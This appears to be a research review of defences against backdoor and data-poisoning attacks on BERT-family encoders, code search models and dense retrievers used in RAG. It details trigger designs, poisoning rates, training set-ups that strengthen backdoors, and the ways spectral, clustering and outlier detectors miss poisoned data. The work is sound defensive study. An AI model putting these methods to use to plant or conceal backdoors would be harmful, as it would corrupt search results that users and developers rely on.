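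Zhu, Jin and colleagues repeated only part of the image study in *DIFT* (AAAI 2026), attacking SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL on the same three datasets, again at a poisoning rate of 1%. The frequency trigger worked on 96% to 99% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on 49% to 67% on ImageNet-100. They found, as Li and colleagues had, that poisoned images lay unusually close to one another. This is compatible with a high entanglement ratio, since a small, dense group can sit inside the region of the target class. K-means would be unlikely to separate such a group, because doing so barely reduces the total squared distance.

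Detection results for one attack are a poor guide to others. Across 56 attack settings, Pan and colleagues found that most existing detectors varied widely in performance with the attack and the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues leave text to future work, noting that words are discrete and that a trigger has to preserve the text's meaning. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment on text. It would plant the same trigger in a BERT classifier and a BERT retriever and compare how much the poisoned examples mix with clean ones in each.

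## Detection rates measured on BERT-family encoders

Researchers have tested both detectors on BERT-family models that match queries to documents, but the documents were pieces of code. Three code search studies from 2022 and 2023 report how many poisoned examples spectral signatures found, and one of them also tested activation clustering.

### Code search and its models

A code search engine takes a description such as "read a file line by line" and ranks functions by how well they match it. All three studies used CodeSearchNet, a public collection of about 2.3 million functions, each with a descriptive comment that serves as the query during training.

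All three use CodeBERT, which has the same design as RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It was pre-trained on code and comments in six programming languages. GraphCodeBERT is similar but also uses data flow, a record of how values pass from one variable to another. The results below also include CodeT5, which isn't a BERT model because it has both an encoder and a decoder that generates text.

The attacker usually picks a common query word, such as "file", and adds a trigger to the functions whose queries contain that word. Each function still matches its query, so this is clean-label poisoning. The model learns to give a high score to any function with the trigger when the query contains "file". The attacker can then add the trigger to a function with a security flaw and wait for programmers to copy it.

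### Whether the training was contrastive

There are two common ways to train a model for code search. The first encodes the query and the code as separate vectors and trains with a contrastive loss, as DPR does for questions and passages. The second feeds both texts into one network and trains it to classify whether they belong together. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo et al., 2020) uses the second method, with a binary classification loss on a single output vector, and *Cross-Domain Deep Code Search with Meta Learning* (2022) describes the same set-up. Such a model is a classifier with two labels, "related" and "unrelated", and all the genuine pairs share the first label, whether or not they are poisoned.

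Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *You See What I Want You to See*, describe code search in general as learning separate vectors. They give the triplet loss as an example, which trains a matching pair to score higher than a non-matching one by a set margin, but they do not state which loss they used for CodeBERT. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, do not state their loss either. Both teams fine-tuned the released CodeBERT model, so they may have kept its classification loss.

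Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023) defined a contrastive loss in *BadCS* and used it for their clean models, but they trained the backdoored models to imitate a clean model's scores, with exceptions for poisoned queries. None of the three studies therefore gives a detection rate for a BERT-family encoder that was clearly trained with an ordinary contrastive loss.

### Spectral signatures on three code-search models

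Wan and colleagues scored the whole training set as one group, using only the strongest direction, and set the removal rate at 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Their trigger was a few lines of logging code that never run. The lines were either identical every time ("fixed") or filled in at random from a small grammar ("varied"). In the main attack, they put the trigger into every function whose query contained "file", which made up 6.2% of the training set.

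Besides CodeBERT, they trained two smaller models from scratch, a recurrent network and a Transformer (the architecture BERT uses). To measure the attack, they took functions ranked halfway down the results, added the trigger, and recorded the new position. The table gives that position as a percentage of the full list, so a lower number means a stronger backdoor.

| Model | Trigger | Position after attack | Recall | False positive rate |
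|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Fixed | 4.4% | 26.67% | 4.59% |
| Recurrent network | Varied | 4.5% | 3.10% | 6.04% |
| Transformer | Fixed | 7.9% | 7.84% | 6.35% |
| Transformer | Varied | 8.2% | 4.85% | 6.46% |
| CodeBERT | Fixed | 29.1% | 6.10% | 8.63% |
| CodeBERT | Varied | 38.0% | 9.76% | 8.32% |

Only the first row's result is clearly better than random flagging, with recall almost six times the false positive rate. With the varied trigger, recall fell to half the false positive rate, even though the same network learned an equally strong backdoor. The random variation in the trigger may have split the shift among several directions.

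The backdoor was weak on CodeBERT. The triggered functions moved only from the middle of the list to the top 29% or 38%, and none reached the top five. The encoder may have learned too little about the trigger for any detector to pick it up. Wan and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to the complexity of source code and the difficulty of choosing a suitable hidden state.

The removal rule depends only on the poisoning rate, so if 6.2% of the pairs were poisoned, the method should have flagged about 9.3% of the data for every model. The reported rates instead imply that it flagged about 6% for the recurrent network and 8.4% for CodeBERT.

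### Both detectors against a better-hidden trigger

Sun and colleagues used a trigger that is harder to notice. Their attack, BADCODE, adds a short token to a function or variable name. The token is always the same in the "fixed" version and is one of five in the "mixed" version. They compared BADCODE with Wan and colleagues' logging-code trigger on CodeBERT and CodeT5 fine-tuned on Python functions. They poisoned every pair whose query contained the target word, so the poisoning rate was 6.2% for "file", 5.1% for "data" and 11.9% for "return".

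They ran both detectors for the first two words, which gave 16 combinations of model, word and trigger. These are six of them:

| Model | Target word | Trigger | Clustering recall | Clustering false positive rate | Spectral recall | Spectral false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | file | Logging code, fixed | 32.76% | 35.49% | 7.84% | 7.60% |
| CodeBERT | file | Token in name, fixed | 16.61% | 27.43% | 5.25% | 7.67% |
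| CodeBERT | file | Token in name, mixed | 12.46% | 17.37% | 6.97% | 9.71% |
| CodeBERT | data | Token in name, fixed | 3.80% | 7.55% | 5.25% | 7.64% |
| CodeT5 | file | Logging code, varied | 12.46% | 17.37% | 8.50% | 7.47% |
| CodeT5 | data | Token in name, fixed | 16.20% | 26.73% | 6.20% | 7.14% |

Neither detector did better than chance. Across the 16 combinations, spectral recall ranged from 5.25% to 8.50% and the false positive rate from 7.12% to 9.71%. Recall exceeded the false positive rate in only four cases, by at most about one percentage point. For activation clustering, recall was below the false positive rate in all 16 combinations, averaging 13.9% compared with 18.6%. A defender who deleted the flagged functions in the second row would raise the poisoning rate from 6.2% to about 7.1%.

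The clustering results for CodeBERT with the mixed token and CodeT5 with the varied logging code have the same two figures, 12.46% and 17.37%. Two models with different triggers are unlikely to match on both to two decimal places, so one row may be a copying error. The other 14 rows lead to the same conclusion.

The cut-off doesn't explain the spectral result. In most rows, the rates imply that the method flagged about 7.5% of the training set, 1.5 times a 5% poisoning rate. At most 6.2% of the data was poisoned, so a perfect ranking would have caught all of it. A weak backdoor doesn't explain the result well either. On CodeBERT with the word "file", the fixed token was a stronger trigger than the fixed logging code. It moved triggered functions to the top 10% on average, compared with the top 34% for the logging code, yet the spectral method found fewer of the functions with the token.

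On CodeBERT, the flagged cluster held about 35% of the data in one run and about 7.5% in another, although the training sets differed only in which 5% or 6% of the functions had been altered. Most of the difference in cluster size must come from how k-means divided the clean functions.

Recall can also fall below the false positive rate when the trigger doesn't affect the detector's scores. The poisoned functions aren't a random sample because they all answer queries containing the same word. If functions that handle files tend to be closer to the average than others, a detector will flag fewer of them even when they are clean. Scoring the same functions before and after adding the trigger would separate the two effects, but Sun and colleagues do not report that comparison.

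People did much better than the detectors. Sun and colleagues asked six computer science students to look for poisoned functions in sets of 100, of which 25 contained a trigger. Three of the students had seen examples of backdoors in text, and by majority vote they found all 25 functions with the varied logging code and raised one false alarm. With the fixed token, which was designed to be hard to see, they found 10 of 25 (40% recall) and wrongly flagged about 8 of the 75 clean functions (an 11% false positive rate). The students knew that some functions were poisoned and had only 100 to read, so this doesn't provide a way to clean 400,000 functions.

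### A stronger attack on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

Qi and colleagues achieved much stronger backdoors. They used dirty-label poisoning, adding a rare keyword to some queries and pairing each with an unrelated function containing a trigger. The number of poisoned pairs was 10% of the training set. The trigger was either logging code (a simple loop in Java) or a new name for the function.

They also changed the training method. The backdoored model learned to reproduce a clean model's scores for ordinary queries, but for poisoned queries it learned to give every triggered function among the candidates 1.5 times the clean model's highest score. The attacker must control the training, so the attack doesn't apply to a defender who trains an encoder on data from elsewhere.

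This training could make detection easier or harder. Unlike a contrastive loss, the imitation loss doesn't push apart triggered pairs in the same batch, so triggered functions might form a tighter group. But the model must also keep the clean model's scores for ordinary queries, which could keep triggered functions close to where they would otherwise be.

Qi and colleagues tested two detectors, spectral signatures and backdoor keyword identification. The second hides one token at a time and measures how much the model's internal vector changes, on the assumption that a trigger affects it strongly. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes the next step, removing the training examples that contain the suspicious keyword. The table gives results for the two BERT-family models. Attack success is the share of triggered functions that moved from position 500 into the top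 five.

| Language and trigger | Model | Attack success | Spectral recall | Spectral false positive rate | Keyword recall | Keyword false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, fixed code | CodeBERT | 97.8% | 16.77% | 13.27% | 0% | 9.39% |
| Python, fixed code | GraphCodeBERT | 92.3% | 28.85% | 12.07% | 0% | 9.39% |
| Python, new name | CodeBERT | 98.2% | 17.44% | 13.21% | 85.71% | 1.34% |
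| Python, new name | GraphCodeBERT | 91.5% | 20.13% | 12.94% | 71.42% | 2.68% |
| Java, fixed code | CodeBERT | 95.3% | 9.17% | 13.97% | 0% | 9.17% |
| Java, fixed code | GraphCodeBERT | 83.1% | 7.33% | 14.15% | 0% | 9.17% |
| Java, new name | CodeBERT | 93.6% | 5.50% | 14.33% | 90.00% | 0.91% |
| Java, new name | GraphCodeBERT | 80.9% | 28.44% | 12.05% | 80.00% | 1.83% |

The best spectral result was 28.85% recall at a false positive rate of 12.07%, more than twice the recall expected from random flagging at that rate. CodeBERT's recall never reached 18%, and in both Java experiments it was below the false positive rate. With varied logging code, which the table leaves out, spectral recall was below the false positive rate for both models in both languages. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in every case, so weak backdoors can't explain the failures here.

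The keyword detector found most of the renamed functions but none of the functions with inserted code. A likely reason is that hiding one token disrupts a new name, which is only a few tokens long, but leaves the rest of a logging statement for the model to recognise. On the two smaller models, which Qi and colleagues trained from scratch, the detector also found 29% to 100% of the functions with inserted code.

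The test samples appear to have been very small. Every spectral recall for Python is a whole number divided by 149, and the false positive rates fit a detector that flagged 223 functions, or 1.5 times 149. The Python test set has 14,918 functions, so Qi and colleagues probably ran the detector on about a tenth of it, with 149 poisoned functions, and not on the training data that a defender would want to clean. By the same arithmetic, the keyword detector was tested on only 14 poisoned functions in Python and 10 in Java, so its 85.71% is 12 out of 14.

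In the best spectral result, the detector would have caught 43 of 149 poisoned functions, compared with about 20 expected by chance. That gap is too large to be luck, but the sample is small enough that recall on a larger set could plausibly fall between about 22% and 36%.

Qi and colleagues also poisoned the data without their special training method, which is closer to what an outside attacker could do to a contrastive encoder. Attack success on the two BERT-family models was then between 0.6% and 9.2%. They report no detection rates for those models.

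### Whether better settings would have found the poison

Le and colleagues showed that the usual settings for spectral signatures are often poor for code models, so the detector may have failed in code search because researchers configured it badly. Its three main settings are the number of directions, the share of examples to remove, and the model that supplies the vectors.

Their study contains strong evidence that CodeBERT and CodeT5 can separate poisoned code from clean code. In the attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, the best settings removed 15% of the data and left a training set that was between 99.67% and 99.83% clean. The share of kept examples that are clean depends on the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, the recall $R$ and the share removed $f$:

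$$\text{clean share of kept data} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon(1-R)}{1-f}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $f = 0.15$, the reported values give a recall between 94% and 97% and a false positive rate of about 11%. This kind of detector therefore worked well here, but it performed at chance level on the same two pre-trained models in the code-search study by Sun and colleagues.

However, the models in this study summarised functions rather than searching for them. Every poisoned example had the same target output, a sentence claiming that the function loads safely from the disk. This fixed output works much like a class label because all the poisoned examples have to lead to it. In the clean-label attacks on code search, each poisoned function keeps its own query. The difference in task could explain the gap even if both sets of researchers had used the same settings.

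The number of directions had a large effect only at the lowest poisoning rate. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded after the defence, averaged over the other settings:

| Poisoning rate | 1 to 3 directions | 10 to 50 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The code-search studies poisoned about 5% to 10% of the data. Judging by the summarisation results, using ten directions instead of one would have made little difference on average at those rates. Some individual cases improved much more than the average, however. When the trigger was identical dead code and the poisoning rate was 5%, the attack succeeded 98% of the time after a defence with the usual settings and 28% of the time with the best ones. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78% to 67%.

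There is also reason to expect some benefit from using more directions in code search. In the earlier example with one topic axis, a group making up 6.2% of the data and lying 6 units away would raise the variance along its own axis to 3.1, enough to determine the strongest direction. If the spectral score fails at that rate, either the poisoned group has moved much less than 6 units or the natural axes of variation are much stronger than in the example. More directions can help in the second case, but not if the poisoned functions have hardly moved. Chance-level recall along one direction doesn't show which explanation is true, and none of the three code-search studies reports results for different numbers of directions.

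Le and colleagues recommend using many directions for low poisoning rates and few for high ones. To estimate the rate, they suggest checking the model's score on a test set from the same suspect source. If the score is far above the model's published results, the poisoning rate may be high. At a 10% rate, CodeBERT's summarisation score on a test set with the same share of poison rose from 17.7 to about 26, because the model had learned to produce the attacker's sentence. This check is less informative for a clean-label attack on search, since most pairs would still have the right answer.

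Le and colleagues also recommend judging settings by the share of the kept data that is clean, instead of by recall. Across all their experiments, the clean share had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success, compared with 0.31 for recall. This is partly because recall doesn't reflect the poisoning rate. But the formula above implies that at a fixed rate the two measures should rank the settings in nearly the same order. At a 5% rate, Le and colleagues report correlations of 0.57 for the clean share and −0.05 for recall, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. A defender can't calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

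Their "false positive rate" is also defined differently from the one in the code-search studies. They divide the clean flagged examples by all flagged examples, which gives one minus precision, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 7% to 14% in the tables above.

For a trigger that adapts to each function, Le and colleagues compared the lengths of the poisoned functions the method missed and those it detected. With CodeBERT's vectors at a 5% rate, the missed functions averaged 164 tokens and the detected ones 126. With CodeT5's vectors, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 44 tokens against 59. The score thus seems to depend partly on ordinary properties of the code, such as its length, and the effect differs between models. In a search engine's training data, where functions vary widely in length and purpose, this could hide a small shift caused by a trigger.

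### Clustering in text classifiers

Results from classifiers help show whether the problem lies in matching queries to documents or in language models more generally. CUBE (Cui et al., 2022) is a defence that resembles activation clustering but groups all the training data in representation space and removes the outliers.

*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested CUBE on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The attackers changed the labels and poisoned only 0.3% of the data. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by 2 to 6 percentage points. The strongest attack succeeded 95.6% of the time without the defence and 92.2% with it. Clustering evidently doesn't always stop an attack, even when the classifier has only two labels. Chen and colleagues separated film reviews perfectly, but at a much higher poisoning rate.

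The SST-2 experiment doesn't show how many poisoned sentences CUBE found. CUBE may have removed most of them and left enough for the backdoor to survive, or it may have found very few. Its result therefore can't be compared directly with the recall figures from code search.

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) examines the clusters more directly, though in Vicuna-7B, a model that generates text. On WebQA, a set of factual questions, CUBE's silhouette scores were negative, meaning the average example lay closer to another group than to its own. CUBE also marked many clean examples as poisoned. The attacked model had no class labels to organise its representations, and in that respect it resembles a text retriever more than a sentiment classifier does.

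## Triggered queries and planted passages in dense text retrievers

The code-search studies looked for poison in a model's training or test data. An operator who runs a retriever trained by someone else can usually inspect only the search corpus and the incoming queries. Long and colleagues measured how a backdoored DPR retriever behaves in this setting.

### A backdoor that grammatical errors activate

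Long and colleagues drew their trigger errors from NUCLE, a collection of essays by students learning English in which annotators had marked the mistakes. They used the corrections to build a table of swaps, such as replacing "the" with "a" or leaving it out, and gave each swap a probability based on how often the students made that mistake. They then added errors to the chosen texts, altering up to one word in ten.

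Training followed the DPR recipe, with 127 in-batch and 128 hard negatives per question. In the poisoned 20% of pairs, both texts contained errors. The attackers also planted 10,000 passages containing errors, which they picked at random from the Wikipedia corpus. They counted the attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared among the top results. The table gives the results for Natural Questions and for SQuAD, a set of questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs.

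| Dataset | Retriever | Questions | Attack success, top 5 | Attack success, top 50 | Correct passage in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Clean | Correct | 0.53% | 2.08% | 68.5% |
| Natural Questions | Backdoored | Correct | 0.53% | 2.33% | 67.4% |
| Natural Questions | Backdoored | With errors | 18.92% | 46.04% | 47.9% |
| SQuAD | Clean | Correct | 0.20% | 1.77% | 33.5% |
| SQuAD | Backdoored | Correct | 1.46% | 6.12% | 34.1% |
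| SQuAD | Backdoored | With errors | 52.22% | 74.02% | 23.0% |

Fifty passages drawn at random from this corpus would include a planted one about 2.4% of the time. On Natural Questions, the backdoored retriever returns planted passages at that same rate when the questions are well-written, so an operator testing it with such questions would notice nothing. On SQuAD, its rate for well-written questions is more than three times that of the clean retriever, but only someone who already knew which passages were planted could measure this.

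Long and colleagues did not test the clean DPR retriever on questions with errors, so the table doesn't show how much of the attack's success depends on the backdoor, or how much of the lost accuracy comes from the errors themselves. They did make this comparison for Contriever, a retriever pre-trained without labelled pairs. For questions with errors, the clean version returned a planted passage in its top 25 results 8.9% of the time, and the backdoored version 35.5%. A clean retriever may therefore already tend to match faulty questions with faulty passages, a tendency the backdoor strengthens about fourfold.

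### Attack success with different negatives

The attacker has no control over the negatives, which the victim chooses. Long and colleagues trained DPR on WebQuestions, which has about 2,400 training questions, with several mixtures of negatives. In two runs, they also removed all poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives.

| Negatives per question | Attack success, correct questions | Attack success, questions with errors | Correct passage in top 5, correct questions |
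|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 1.67% | 14.71% | 51.1% |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 7.04% | 25.69% | 46.4% |
| 127 in-batch and 128 hard | 3.74% | 35.29% | 59.7% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 3.94% | 32.92% | 60.9% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard, poisoned ones removed | 21.95% | 72.69% | 58.0% |
| 128 hard | 40.85% | 82.73% | 60.2% |

The attack success rates are for the top 50 results. At a 20% poisoning rate, about 13 of 63 in-batch negatives would be poisoned, and removing them more than doubled the success rate. This supports the explanation, derived from the gradient of the contrastive loss, that triggered negatives push triggered pairs apart.

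The backdoor also becomes less selective without poisoned negatives. When training used only hard negatives, 41% of correct questions returned a planted passage. One likely reason is that correct questions were never paired with a faulty passage as a negative, so training did not push them away from such passages. This makes the attack easier to notice, since planted passages would keep appearing in unrelated searches. The usual accuracy test would still not reveal it, because the retriever found the correct passage as often as it did with mixed negatives.

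A defender who trains the retriever could use only in-batch negatives, but the correct passage would then be in the top 5 for 51% of questions without errors, instead of 60%. The attack would also still work on about one in seven questions with errors.

### Likelihood, vector length and paraphrasing

Long and colleagues tested two filters that inspect the corpus. One uses GPT-2, an older language model, to compute how probable each word of a passage is given the words before it. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a low score to text that reads like nonsense. The other filter looks at the length of the passage's vector. DPR scores a passage by the dot product

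$$q \cdot p = \|q\|\,\|p\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A longer passage vector raises the score for every query within 90 degrees of it, so an attacker who optimises a passage to rank highly may make its vector unusually long.

The likelihood test compared 210,000 Wikipedia passages with 100 passages containing grammatical errors and 10 passages from an earlier attack by Zhong and colleagues, which replaces words one at a time to raise a passage's score. The likelihoods of the 10 optimised passages were clearly separate from those of the Wikipedia text. The 100 ungrammatical passages overlapped with Wikipedia text in both likelihood and vector length. These results are shown only as plots of distributions, with no recall or false positive rate for either filter. Even so, a passage with a few wrong articles and verb endings is unlikely to be among the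 strangest texts in a large corpus.

Paraphrasing worked much better. When ChatGPT rewrote each faulty question before the search, top-50 attack success on WebQuestions fell from 15.26% to 1.33%, slightly below the 1.43% for questions that were correct from the start. The 15.26% rate is lower than the 35.29% in the main experiment, apparently because this test used the smaller corpus. Both corpora had the same share of planted passages, so small-scale tests may understate how often the attack succeeds.

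Long and colleagues call paraphrasing impractical because developers must deploy it in advance and a rewrite may change what the user asked. However, paraphrasing can work even if the operator doesn't know the trigger, as long as the trigger disappears when a language model rewrites the question. This is likely for grammatical errors and less likely for an unusual name or a product code. An operator could also detect triggered queries by flagging those whose results change much more than usual after paraphrasing, but this is untested.

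### Whether the poisoned texts separate

Long and colleagues did not run spectral signatures or activation clustering, so their study does not show whether the poisoned texts separate from clean ones. As of October 2026, Xu, Hua and Xiao's evaluation on query embeddings appears to be the only published test of the two detectors on a natural-language retriever. No known study applies them to a retriever with this grammatical backdoor.

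The attack success rates are only indirect evidence. They show that errors move a question closer to faulty passages than to competing ones, but not how far compared with the ordinary variation between topics. Separation may also depend on the kind of error. With a single kind as the trigger, top-50 success on WebQuestions ranged from 7% for prepositions to 32% for synonyms, so some errors probably change the embeddings much more than others.

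The missing experiment would be simple to run. Natural Questions has about 58,900 training questions, so the 20% rate gives roughly 11,800 poisoned pairs. That rate is far higher than most at which the detectors have struggled, so failure would be strong evidence against them. Success would be weaker evidence in their favor, because the attack also worked at 5%, the lowest rate that Long and colleagues tried.

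### Passages that rank highly without a backdoor

Most filters for planted passages were designed for a different attack, in which the retriever is clean and the attacker shapes the text to rank highly. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2025) describes one such attack on publicly available models with fixed weights. The attack starts from a genuine passage and changes the words as much as possible while keeping the vector close to the original. A passage about earning interest on loans becomes a string of words such as "to to to money to taxes", which the retriever still treats as relevant.

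These passages have lower perplexity than those made by word replacement, meaning that a language model assigns their words higher probability on average, so a likelihood filter is less likely to catch them. A filter that uses only vectors may also miss them, since the attack aims to reproduce the vector of a genuine passage.

Long and colleagues planted passages of ordinary text with a few mistakes. A retriever without the backdoor is unlikely to favour them over millions of other passages. A filter that looks for optimised text or copies of a query can therefore work well against attacks on clean retrievers but miss these passages.

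Paraphrasing a question removes a grammatical trigger but keeps the question's meaning, so it does not reliably stop planted passages that match that meaning. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, attacked clean retrievers with passages that copied a likely question and added false or private information after it. When GPT-4 reworded the question before the search, the planted passage still ranked in the top two in about 80% of cases or more for most combinations of retriever and question set.

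### Distance from known clean passages

The attack by Xian and colleagues works because of how encoders combine texts. If a question $q$ and an added text $t$ have nearly perpendicular vectors, the vector of the two joined together is roughly

$$f(q \oplus t) \approx f(q) + v, \qquad v \cdot f(q) \approx 0$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $\oplus$ joins the texts. The added text shifts the vector sideways, so the score with the original question hardly changes. A genuine passage is much further away. With Contriever, the angle between medical questions and the five passages it ranked highest was about 70 degrees on average.

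Their defence uses a set of passages known to be clean, the anchor set, and measures how far a new passage lies from it:

$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma_\beta^{-1}(x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_\beta = (1-\beta)S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the anchor vectors, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the term in $\beta$, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared movement along each principal direction by the clean variance in that direction. The $\beta$ term mixes in the average variance, which keeps the calculation stable when the anchor set is small.

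A shift of 1 unit adds 0.5 to the score along a direction with variance 2, and 20 along a direction with variance 0.05. The score is thus most sensitive in directions where clean passages hardly vary, whereas a spectral score follows the direction where the suspect data vary most. Topic differences therefore don't hide the poison, but the defender needs trusted passages.

Xian and colleagues tested it on three medical corpora, including about 2 million sampled PubMed abstracts. With MedCPT, a biomedical retriever, and Specter, a scientific one, it detected over 98% of planted passages, while a filter on vector length detected fewer than half. With Contriever, both filters detected over 95%. Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors, so the length filter probably benefited from a difference in text length, which an attacker could remove. They also attacked a legal question set, with success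 rates between 78% and 92%, but reported detection figures only for the medical corpora.

They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchor scores, so about 5% of clean anchor passages exceed it. A similar rate in the PubMed sample would mean about 100,000 false alarms. Passages on subjects missing from the anchor set would probably exceed the threshold more often. An operator who checks new documents before adding them may accept losing one clean document in 20, but that rate is a serious drawback when cleaning an existing corpus.

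All the planted passages in these tests targeted clean retrievers. The method might also find passages that depend on a backdoor, if the trigger moves them in a direction where clean passages vary little and the defender computes the anchor vectors with the suspect encoder. Precision would still be very low. If the filter found 98% of the 10,000 passages that Long and colleagues planted and flagged 5% of the other 21 million, fewer than one in 100 flagged passages would be planted.

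### Clustering the retrieved passages

At a poisoning rate of 0.048%, a group of planted passages 6 units from the clean mean would add only about 0.017 to the variance of the whole corpus, far too little for a spectral score to detect. Some filters therefore inspect only the passages the retriever returns for a query, where one planted passage among five results is a poisoning rate of 20%.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies such a filter to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using retrieved passages. It focuses on an attack in which someone plants several passages that support the same wrong answer to a chosen question. Because these passages resemble one another, the filter splits the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means and flags the tighter group as suspicious. It then measures how much wording the flagged passages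 share, using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts, and keeps the passages if they share little.

The table shows results on Natural Questions with BERT embeddings when the retriever returns five passages. The F1 scores measure how well the filter finds planted passages.

| Passages planted for the question | F1 with wording check | Clean passages kept | F1 without wording check | Clean passages kept |
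|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 74.2% | – | 52.0% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 78.5% | 35.5% | 55.8% |
| 2 | 77.8% | 82.0% | 51.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 89.0% | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 73.2% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 97.2% | – | 52.0% | – |

The filter works well when there are at least two planted passages. A single planted passage cannot form a cluster, and F1 drops to 5.6%. Zhou and colleagues intended this, since the wording check protects clean passages when few passages are planted. Without the wording check, F1 for one planted passage is 35.5%, only a little better than the 29% expected from discarding half the passages at random.

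The second stage has to handle a single planted passage. The language model writes what it can about the question from its training, compares this with the retrieved text and discards whatever conflicts or is irrelevant. With Llama 3.1 8B and one planted passage, the attack succeeded on 73% of questions without a defence, 50% after clustering and 9% after both stages. With two planted passages, clustering alone reduced the success rate from 93% to 2%.

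Even with no attack, the filter discards about a quarter of the clean passages in this table, and between 12% and 33% across the three datasets and three embedding models in the full experiment. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss on NeoQA, a dataset of questions about invented events, which a language model can't answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. The paper reports that the drop is not specific to the default similarity threshold.

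Newer filters of this type also have trouble with genuine passages that resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups retrieved passages by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, then removes the most suspicious group. In one of its case studies, five planted passages formed their own group, and the filter removed only those. In another, the five planted passages shared a group with four genuine ones that contained the right answer, and the filter removed all nine, leaving a single irrelevant passage. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes clustering the corpus and removing documents that lie too close to a cluster's centre. Unlike spectral signatures and distance from an anchor set, this rule flags documents for being close rather than far away, so it could remove natural hubs from a clean corpus.

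Zhou and colleagues tested their filter on passages aimed at clean retrievers, and the cases described for the two newer filters also involve passages written for a particular question. Long and colleagues planted faulty Wikipedia passages that cover random subjects and share little wording, so TrustRAG's check would probably keep them even if several appeared in the same results.

Planted passages are often irrelevant to the question, which could expose them. In one example from Long and colleagues, the retriever returns an advertisement for a fringed skirt in response to a faulty question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid. A separate model without the backdoor could score the relevance of each retrieved passage and reject the advertisement. This check is untested against such a backdoor. An attacker who knew which topics users ask about could get past it by planting faulty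 passages on those topics.

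## Detectors that measure how crowded an example's neighbourhood is

Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a group of examples varies most, and activation clustering splits the group in two. An older family of outlier detectors instead scores each example by how crowded its neighbourhood is. These detectors need no class labels, and Huang and colleagues found that they work well on CLIP.

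### Distance to the k-th neighbour, and SLOF

The simplest score is the distance from an example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, or k-distance, which is small in crowded regions and large for isolated examples. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, call it a global measure because it applies one scale of distance to the whole dataset. As a result, ordinary examples in naturally sparser regions get misleadingly high scores.

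The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an example's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the k-distance of $x$ and $N_k(x)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means that $x$ is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 means that it is more isolated than they are.

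Suppose a dense group lies on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a sparse group lies at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a single poisoned example lies at 9. With $k = 2$, the scores of some of these points are:

| Position | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (middle of the dense group) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (edge of the dense group) | 2 | 2 |
| 9 (poisoned) | 6 | 4.5 |
| 70 (middle of the sparse group) | 10 | 1 |
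| 90 (edge of the sparse group) | 20 | 2 |

The k-distance ranks every member of the sparse group as more suspicious than the poisoned example, while SLOF ranks the poisoned example first.

But SLOF misses the first poisoned example if the attacker adds two more at 9.1 and 9.2. The three are one another's nearest neighbours, and their scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, below the scores at the edges of the clean groups. A neighbourhood detector can miss any poisoned group with more than $k$ members, however far it lies from the clean data.

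### Allowing for local dimension

SLOF treats an example whose k-distance is twice that of its neighbours as half as crowded. This is correct when the data lie along a line. In a plane, a circle of twice the radius has four times the area, so the example's surroundings are only a quarter as crowded, and in $m$ dimensions they are $1/2^m$ as crowded. Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the data around any one point usually spread out in far fewer directions, and the number of these directions is called the local dimension. If 10 examples lie within distance 1 of a point and 80 lie within distance 2, the local dimension there is $\ln 8 / \ln 2 = 3$.

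Anderberg and colleagues' detector, DAO (for "dimensionality-aware outlier detection"), raises each ratio in the SLOF formula to the power of the local dimension estimated at the neighbour $o$:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \left(\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

SLOF is the special case in which every local dimension is 1.

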